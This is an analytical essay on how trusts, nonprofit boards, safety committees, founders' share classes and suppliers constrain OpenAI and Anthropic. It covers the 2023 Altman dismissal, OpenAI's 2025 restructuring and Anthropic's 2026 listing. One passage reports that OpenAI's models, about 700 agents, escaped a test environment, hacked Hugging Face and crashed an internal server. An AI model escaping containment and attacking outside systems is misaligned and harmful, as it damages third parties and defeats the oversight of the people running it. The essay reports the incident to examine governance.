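Suppose a trust can veto the dismissal of an AI developer's head of safety. The chief executive wants to release a model early, and the head of safety objects. Over three months, the executives move half of her staff to other projects and stop inviting her to meetings. She resigns and signs an agreement not to discuss it, and the trustees read about it in the news. Like the Dow Jones committee, they cannot use their veto, because she resigned and was not dismissed.

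The charter could close most of this gap. It could treat any departure as a dismissal until the trustees have interviewed the person alone, forbid agreements that stop former staff from talking to the trustees, and require notice before anyone cuts the safety team's budget or computing power. It could let the trustees name a temporary replacement, so the chief executive would gain nothing by acting first. It could also pause the release automatically while the post was vacant. The pause would matter most if the trustees were reluctant to act, because the executives would need them to approve a successor before the release could go ahead.

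## OpenAI: control by a nonprofit

The Dow Jones committee could only approve or reject a change of editor. OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more power because it could dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. OpenAI has since reorganised, and the nonprofit now controls the company through special shares and a safety committee.

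### A company inside a charity

OpenAI's founders set it up in Delaware in December 2015 as a corporation without stock (certificate of incorporation in OpenAI, 2017), so nobody could gain control by buying shares. Its purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people can, benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign to preserve the nonprofit's control, stresses that this purpose differs from building AGI. OpenAI could serve it by holding a model back. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead.

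Training large models soon cost more than donations could cover. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could return no more than $1 billion, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The caps reduced what investors could gain from an extraordinary success, but they did not limit votes, and an investor who had made 20 times their money still had reason to want more profit.

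The nonprofit's board protected the purpose more directly, because it governed the subsidiary. Investors did not elect the directors. A majority of the directors could add or remove members, so *Non-profit motives* called the board "answerable only to itself". In November 2023 the board had six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

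### 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Altman on a video call that the board had fired him, according to Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, as retold in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no details, according to Fortune (2023). Brockman, who chaired the board, had not known about the meeting. The other directors removed him from the board as well, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

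Over the weekend, the board negotiated about whether to bring the two men back. Murati wanted to rehire them in different roles. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

Early on Monday 20 November, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. OpenAI employees wrote to the board the same day, threatening to join the new team unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They said that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Within a day, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed the letter. They included Sutskever and Murati, who was the first to sign, although she had earlier told the board about problems with Altman's management.

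Late on 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. The economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm reviewed his dismissal.

### Which test did the board's power fail?

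The board had the power to dismiss Altman. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law who testified at a later trial, described choosing and evaluating the chief executive as one of a nonprofit board's particularly important responsibilities. The law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, though it did not think Altman's conduct had required them to fire him.

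The board had trouble getting information well before it dismissed Altman. Toner testified in May 2026 that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She described this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns for about a year before the vote, and Murati that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The directors eventually believed they knew enough about Altman, but they knew much less about how the staff would react and misjudged even the executive who had brought them complaints.

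The directors were also willing to act, at least at first. According to the staff letter, they had told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. But Microsoft's offer made that position hard to defend. If the staff had left for Microsoft, they would probably have gone on building the same kind of models at an ordinary company with no nonprofit above it, so holding out might have damaged the mission the directors were trying to protect.

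In the end, the board's power did not prove durable, although durability had looked like its strongest point. Nobody outside the board could vote the directors out, and nobody changed the bylaws, but Altman's supporters got most of the directors replaced by making it too hard for them to stay. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that knows which project it wants gets that project because the staff cannot leave to work on their own favourite elsewhere, but OpenAI's staff could.

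*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, credits Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force" with bringing Altman back. It treats the episode as a sign of "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure. The term may describe OpenAI's history since 2019 well, but the board was defeated in less than a week, probably in part because the directors gave the staff almost no reasons for firing Altman. They might have kept more support if they had shown their evidence.

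The events are also weak evidence about how a dispute over a dangerous model would end. The law firm's review found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of a product, though Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the exact causes remain contested. Employees who sided with Altman over a vague complaint about candour might side with a board that could point to a serious threat to the public. But they would also have money and jobs at stake, so the board could not count on their support.

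### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself, while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in areas like health, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review that October. She represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, in this case all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also involved because he supervises charities that operate or hold assets in that state.

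Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI who by then ran a competitor, led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. OpenAI then considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a hostile takeover, according to *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025). Those rights would have protected the existing board and management as well as the mission. Ownership caps can have the same double effect.

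In May 2025 the nonprofit's board announced that it would stay in control after all. In a letter to California's attorney general defending the revised plan, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to "serious deliberation", talks with civic leaders and engagement with the two attorneys general. Jennings' office said the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the original plan, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to listen to them, though Musk's bid may also have played a part.

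OpenAI completed its recapitalization, a restructuring of its ownership, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the earlier structure and the December 2024 proposal.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
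| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control of management | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Profit and the mission | Mission came first | Directors could balance the two | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No caps, as OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 | No caps |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2% of the equity, plus profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
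| AGI, if OpenAI builds it | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |

### Class N stock

When the recapitalization closed, the foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, which only the foundation holds, and does not depend on its 26% stake.

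The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the foundation's board "the sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells material assets, agrees to a merger that counts as a liquidation, or weakens the rights of Class N shares. It needs the same approval to create new shares with votes on directors, with some exceptions for one existing class of stock. Class N is therefore a much stronger version of the golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets the government choose only one director.

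Other shareholders can push back only by removing directors, which takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. If that means two-thirds of all the shares, the foundation cannot block a removal with its 26% alone, but it needs allies with only a little over 7%. If nearly all the other investors united against it, they could remove two directors a year from a board of seven. Repeated removals could put pressure on the foundation, but it would appoint the replacements, so investors could not put their own people on the board.

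Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that the foundation could sell its whole stake and keep control of the board through Class N. This would help if the foundation needed cash for its charitable work, but it also means that a body with no financial stake in the company might one day choose all its directors. Bracy wants the US stock market regulator to look into this before OpenAI lists its shares. Not For Private Gain (2026) says OpenAI was reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner, and calls for a public promise that the foundation's rights will survive the listing.

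The foundation could most easily lose control by giving it up. Its powers last only "so long as" it holds Class N shares, and under the memorandum its own board decides whether to surrender them. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a cut in its Class N rights. This is more protection than Britain gave Jaguar, whose golden share a minister could waive without asking anyone. But notice doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so one who objected would have to persuade a judge within three weeks or try to undo the change afterwards.

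Dismissing Altman may also have become harder. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to fire the chief executive, whereas the old rule required a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) attributes this finding to Schizer, Musk's expert witness. The change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI lists eight foundation directors, so the old rule would require five votes if everybody took part. Six of the eight are non-employ, non-executive members of the company's board, so the new rule requires four. The new rule would not have prevented Altman's firing in 2023, when all three outside directors voted against him. A majority of the foundation's board could also get around the rule by replacing company directors who refused to fire the chief executive.

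### The safety committee

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over the company's direction. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's safety and security actions, under a contract between the foundation and the company.

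On these subjects, OpenAI Group's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" except the mission. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance profit against other interests. Because this rule excludes profit, an attorney general who found board minutes about lost sales would have a real case. In other areas, such as lobbying or pricing, the directors can still put profit ahead of the mission.

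The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and must receive all the information its directors receive, including any extra information about safety. This partly fixes the problem Toner described. But Kolter learns only what executives tell the company's directors, and if executives had kept quiet about ChatGPT, those directors would have had no more warning than Toner did.

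### Do overlapping boards make the control illusory?

Critics mainly object that the foundation's directors would supervise themselves. All of them except Kolter also joined OpenAI Group's board. Not For Private Gain argues that if directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's right to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless". Removing a careless director would fall to that director's colleagues and, in most cases, to the director as well. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the directors largely defer to Altman.

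Some of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI Group's board decides which of its members count as independent.

The foundation's financial interests might also make it less cautious. It owns 26% of the company, so it bears 26% of any loss in value that a delay causes. Its warrant gives it significant additional shares only if the share price rises more than tenfold in 15 years, and Not For Private Gain worries that this will bias the safety committee towards speed. But the stake, which the group valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026, also pays for the foundation's charitable work. These financial incentives probably affect Kolter's committee less than the fact that Altman's colleagues hold most of the seats.

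OpenAI defends the shared directors as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This defense has some merit, because directors who sit on the company's board see its budgets and plans, whereas a separate foundation board would depend on reports. Sharing directors gives the foundation better information but makes the foundation less likely to act against the company.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman is an obvious counterexample, though it lasted less than a week.

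The better reply to the critics is that the appointment rights and safety duties are legally binding and outsiders can enforce them. Foundation directors must act for the mission even when they also sit on another board. The attorneys general can sue if they don't, for example if the safety committee allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Senior company executives must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and the foundation must pay for any experts the state hires to review a major transaction. OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the consent of the state's attorney general. The foundation could also sue the company as a shareholder, since it owns far more than the 2% that Delaware law requires for such a suit.

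How far this helps depends on who holds the attorney general's office. Jennings and Bonta got OpenAI to abandon a plan to end the nonprofit's control, which is better evidence than either official's promises to keep watching. But they were negotiating before OpenAI had completed a deal it badly wanted. Checking a fast-moving company's safety decisions every month is harder and draws less public attention, and a future attorney general may not want to fight a company that brings California thousands of jobs. At Hershey, an attorney general acted quickly when a sale threatened local jobs, but a flawed safety test would probably not bring voters out to protest.

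### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed the charity he had helped fund. The trial began in Oakland in spring 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that on 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case.

The parties disputed when Musk's three years to sue began. OpenAI argued that they had run out because Musk stopped donating directly in 2017 and it had created the for-profit in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was incomplete, or that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The jury also cleared Microsoft because of Musk's delay in suing, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

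The verdict therefore does not decide whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a technicality and announced an appeal. The case still shows how hard it is for a donor to hold a nonprofit to its purpose. Donors may not learn of a change for years, and a judge may decide that they should have known sooner. A donor who owns a competing AI company, as Musk does, also has mixed motives. The trial was most useful for its sworn testimony, which included the first detailed evidence of the safety committee at work.

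### How the foundation has used its powers

Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He reported no pushback. These requests are important evidence that the committee is more than a formality. They would be stronger evidence if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether executives had wanted to release them. A short delay to a model that was already late would reveal little about the committee's power to overrule executives.

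A much harder case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review, about 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

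The committee's power to halt a release did not apply, because the model was still in testing. Its wider right to oversee "model development" covered the tests, so it could have demanded tighter controls if it had known about the warnings in time. As of September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about them. Afterwards, OpenAI put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation.

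Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, nearly a year after the recapitalization. The committee's members are part-time directors. Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked by a lawyer at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain has campaigned against the restructuring from the start, and it admits that much of what it would need to judge compliance is secret. But the foundation could easily answer the criticism about staff by hiring a few full-time experts who report to Kolter.

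The committee gained one expert in September 2026. Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method for training chatbots while at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board and the committee, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). On joining, he warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He will probably be more willing than most directors to oppose a release, but he has only one vote on the foundation's board.

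Christiano's appointment may also bear on the requirement that, by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the foundation's board. The Delaware announcement calls for two such directors, so Christiano would count if he stayed off the company's board. The California memorandum specifies "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. Read strictly, that requires someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 to give up their seat on the company's board.

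## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors, and founders who hold most votes

At OpenAI, nearly the same people run the foundation and the company's board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose members choose directors but do not serve as directors. Anthropic kept the trust when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, but it also gave its founders a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote. The trust has the right to elect four of the seven directors, and the founders can decide almost anything else that shareholders vote on.

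### The trust before the listing

Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). To help keep the company to that purpose, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

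The trust gained its board seats in stages. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one stage in an early version of the charter depended on when the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, so directors whom the trust had not chosen had some say over when it became more powerful. The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. On 14 April, Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, had given the trust's appointees a majority. That was well before September 2027, the deadline the business ethicist Kingston gives for Anthropic's promise, but Kingston judged that the company had only "kinda" kept it.

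The trust's appointees held a majority of the board for only a few weeks. One of them, Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in October. So for about five months, the trust's appointees made up only three of the six sitting directors, although the trust had a right to a majority. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the charter let the chief executive break ties. Dario Amodei could therefore have settled any even split, unless he had a conflict of interest.

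Critics' more basic worry was that shareholders could get rid of the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the early charter had two sets of thresholds. The first required a set portion of the founders' voting stock, at least half of the preferred stock from an early funding round, and at least 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred stock. The second required at least 85% of all votes, excluding the trust's own shares.

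These thresholds may have given shareholders less power than they seemed to. As loops reads the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, converting the trust's stock into ordinary stock required both a supermajority of several classes and the trust's consent. If so, any way to bypass the trustees would have to be in the trust agreement, a separate document that was still secret in early October. Anthropic had said in 2023 that such a way existed. A law paper that Fortune (2026) described in June concluded that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, but that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

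### Five classes of stock

In August, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to protect its founders from outside shareholders. Anthropic described the result in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but together never more than 49.9% |
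| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust, which has one share | None | Elects and removes four directors |
| F | A company owned by seven founders, which has one share | None | 50.1% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026). Neither company can cast general votes with its shares. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the listing, all of it Class N, which carries no general vote. A Class N share generally becomes Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so such a buyer could vote shares that Amazon can't. Any influence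 these companies have on Anthropic must come mainly from their contracts to supply it with computing power and finance.

The general vote elects three directors. Two are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. Anthropic had not named the third when Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, appeared in September. The trust elects the other four. In October, three of those seats were held by Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. The fourth, Kreps's old seat, was still vacant.

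### How one share always has 50.1% of the votes

Suppose that the Class A shares carry *A* votes in total and the founders' single Class F share carries *F*. The founders' share must always have 50.1% of the total, so

*F* / (*A* + *F*) = 0.501, and therefore *F* = 0.501*A* / 0.499 ≈ 1.004*A*.

If there are 10 billion Class A shares, the founders' share carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another 2 billion Class A shares, its votes rise to about 12.05 billion, still 50.1% of the total.

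Ordinary supervoting stock does not adjust in this way. In the earlier invented example, the founder's ten supervoting shares carried 100 of the 190 votes. If that company sold 20 more ordinary shares, the founder would have 100 of 210 votes and lose the majority. Anthropic can sell as much new stock as it needs without its founders losing their majority this way.

Their economic stake is much smaller. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven founders in the group owns about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.68 billion in all. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The seven founders therefore own about 10% of the company, or about 1.4% each. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gave a somewhat higher figure of 2%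 for Dario Amodei before the listing.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but they can vote any Class A stock they keep. Amazon, Google and the public benefit fund hold about a third of the company without votes, so the founders currently own roughly 15% of the Class A stock. This adds about seven percentage points to their 50.1% of the general vote.

| | Founders' share of the company | Founders' share of general votes |
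|---|---|---|
| Now | About 10% | About 57% |
| After giving away 80% | About 2% | About 51.5% |
| After giving away 98% | About 0.2% | Just over 50% |

The last row is the limit, because a founder can give away up to 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F share. The pledged gifts would therefore reduce the founders' claim on profits by four-fifths, but their share of the vote by only about six percentage points.

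Founders with a smaller stake would lose less money if they delayed a dangerous model. But they would still have a large financial interest in the company, since the 48 million shares each founder would keep are worth about $4.3 billion at Anthropic's 20 November closing price of $88.91. A smaller stake also means that the founders would lose less if they ran the company badly, while shareholders still could not outvote them.

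### When the founders disagree or leave

A majority of the founders in the group decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four of the seven current members can direct it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the seven: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

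Ordinary shareholders can decide the result only if the founders cannot form a majority. The Class F votes then generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a proposal that wins 60% of the Class A votes would win 60% of all votes. Amazon and Google would still have no vote.

The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Reuters' account in Ya Libnan also counts founders' successors, so the arrangement may outlast the founders. A founder can lose their place by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. When only three members are left, two will be a majority. After the pledged gifts, those two would own about 0.6% of the company and control just over half of its general votes.

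The trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' share lapses, the Class A shareholders will presumably elect three directors, and the trust will still elect four. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Until then, the founders are the only shareholders with a realistic chance of defeating the trust.

### Can the founders overrule the trust?

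Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. The founders could not vote the trust's powers away with their 50.1% alone. Under Delaware law, a board has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, and the trust elects most of Anthropic's board. A class of stock also gets its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. The trust owns the only Class T share, so it could block such an amendment.

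The weak point is the trust agreement. If it requires the trustees to accept a change that a large enough majority of shareholders wants, their veto protects them only as long as nobody can assemble that majority, so its exact size matters a lot. The early charter set its thresholds partly as percentages of preferred stock. Companies normally convert preferred stock into common stock when they go public, so Anthropic probably had to replace those thresholds.

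The listing also changed who could assemble a supermajority. If the threshold is a percentage of all general votes, outside investors can't reach even 50% without the founders. The founders, with about 57%, would need roughly two-fifths of the remaining votes to reach 75%, and about two-thirds to reach 85%. A supermajority rule would therefore protect the trust well against investors, but much less well against founders whom investors trusted.

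Employees can have a say in who fills one board seat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, one of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. When the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without cause, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and let the employees decide. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that the employees' stock would break ties on some issues.

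A single seat could decide who controls the board. The founders effectively choose three directors and the trust can choose three others without anyone's approval, so the designated director has the deciding vote whenever the two groups disagree. Suppose the executives want to release a model early. The founders' three directors and the designated director vote for the release, and the trust's other three vote against it. The trust then tries to replace the designated director. If the nominating committee refuses and the employees vote to keep the director, the founders and employees have overruled the trust without amending the charter.

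An empty seat might have the same effect. If the committee and the employees rejected each new candidate, the board could split three to three. The founders' side would then win if the chief executive still had the tie-breaking vote that loops found in the pre-listing charter.

Mowshowitz is therefore right about the decisions that matter most, where the founders and the trust are evenly matched. But overruling the trust on one seat would weaken it much less than abolishing it would, because the trust would keep its other three directors and could try again. The founders would also need the nominating committee to start the process. Because Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", it does not require the company to have an independent nominating committee. But if the trust's directors had a majority on the committee, the question might never reach the employees.

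There is a good argument for giving employees this vote. Without it, a few trustees who pick their own successors could take over one of the world's most valuable companies, and nobody could vote them out. Anthropic's employees know more about its models than most shareholders do, and they could equally side with the trust. But the trust could not count on their support, since more than 90% of OpenAI's staff backed the chief executive against the board in 2023.

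### What the trust could do about a release

The trust's formal power is to choose and replace directors. The trustees can also advise the company, but Anthropic states in its filing that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important decisions, but the trust would have to do this through the board. OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power because it can halt a release itself.

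Even directors the trust elected would not have to obey it. Their legal duties are to the company and its shareholders, so they must use their own judgment. If they thought a release was safe enough and the trustees disagreed, the trustees could only try to persuade them or replace them. That could easily take longer than the time left.

The trustees have a good chance of hearing about a dangerous model before Anthropic releases it, because they first receive reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards. Before the listing, the charter also required Anthropic to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, according to loops. The committee at Dow Jones had no such warning before its editor resigned.

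People who work for the executives write these reports, as they do a board's papers, so the trustees would depend on staff to mention a failed test or an argument about what it meant. Anthropic's anonymous reports of suspected policy breaches go to the board, so the directors elected by the trust may learn of a problem that the trustees have not heard about. Anthropic could easily send the trustees those reports too.

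### Would the trustees act?

Four people sat on the trust when Anthropic listed, and a fifth seat was empty. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The newest member is the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who also belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. Kahn (2026) reported his appointment in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

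Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees in 2023, but none of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. The directors the trust had elected as of October had made their careers in entertainment, corporate finance and medicine.

Trustees can choose good directors without being able to test a model, and people who have run large institutions may be better at resisting a forceful chief executive. But at least one trustee or director has to be able to notice when a reassuring safety report leaves out something important. Otherwise, the trustees and their directors will rely on the executives' own experts. The trust could largely solve this problem by giving the vacant board seat to an experienced safety researcher.

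The trustees have also changed quickly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) but was no longer a trustee in October. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees had served less than six months when the company listed. New trustees are probably less willing to challenge people who built the company and have run it for years.

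In other respects the trustees are well placed to be independent. They are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, and the board's nominating committee receives advance notice, according to Zinner. A trustee who annoys the executives therefore needs only the support of fellow trustees to stay on. Trustees can serve any number of one-year terms, so they can also gain experience and confidence. However, the directors of The Times could be equally selective about new members, and they still endorsed their own abolition.

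There is no widely reported case of the trust overruling Anthropic's management. This is weak evidence either way, because the public record would look the same whether the trustees settled disagreements privately or never disagreed. The trust can object publicly in the closing commentary it contributes to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year.

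The long vacancy on the board is more worrying. The trust's main power is to choose directors, and it left one of its four seats empty from May until at least late October. In the same months, the company prepared its listing and designed a share that gave the founders a majority of general votes. A trust determined to keep its majority could have appointed a temporary director within weeks, even if finding a permanent one without conflicts of interest takes longer.

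If the trustees neglected their duties, it is not clear who would make them act. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. But the trust is supposed to restrain the company and its shareholders, and they may well prefer a passive one. OpenAI's foundation has to answer to two attorneys general who represent the public. An attorney general would find it much harder to intervene at Anthropic because it is not a charity.

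## Can suppliers, lenders and staff steer a developer without owning it?

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no general vote. Anthropic also depends on both companies for computing power. If dependence matters more than ownership, their contracts with Anthropic are a better guide to their influence than their shares. Staff could also have influence because a developer depends on them. OpenAI's employees helped get Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave.

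### Leverage without shares

Only a few companies can supply enough specialised chips to train a frontier model. Suppose a developer rents most of its computing power from one of them. If they stopped doing business, the developer would need a year to switch suppliers and would lose $20 billion in sales. The supplier would lose only $3 billion, because it could rent the chips to somebody else within months. The supplier could demand a concession that costs the developer $5 billion, such as dropping a partnership with the supplier's rival, and the developer would be better off agreeing. If the developer had a second supplier and would lose only $4 billion by ending the deal, it would be better off refusing.

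An exclusivity clause strengthens the supplier's position because it stops the developer from arranging another supplier. An investor can gain similar leverage by paying in instalments that each depend on a condition, which the developer then has to keep meeting or ask to have waived.

Loans and leases can give lenders and landlords rights that don't appear in a register of shareholders. These contracts usually have default clauses, so after a missed payment a lender might be able to demand the whole debt at once, or a landlord might take back a data centre. The lender can also offer to overlook the missed payment in return for a say in the business.

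### What the contracts contain

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars in the developers, which had promised to spend much of that money on the investors' cloud services. One cloud company, in much the same position as the supplier in the example above, noted internally that it risked little because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

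At least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. This restriction had a commercial purpose, but it also gave the partner some influence over when the model came out.

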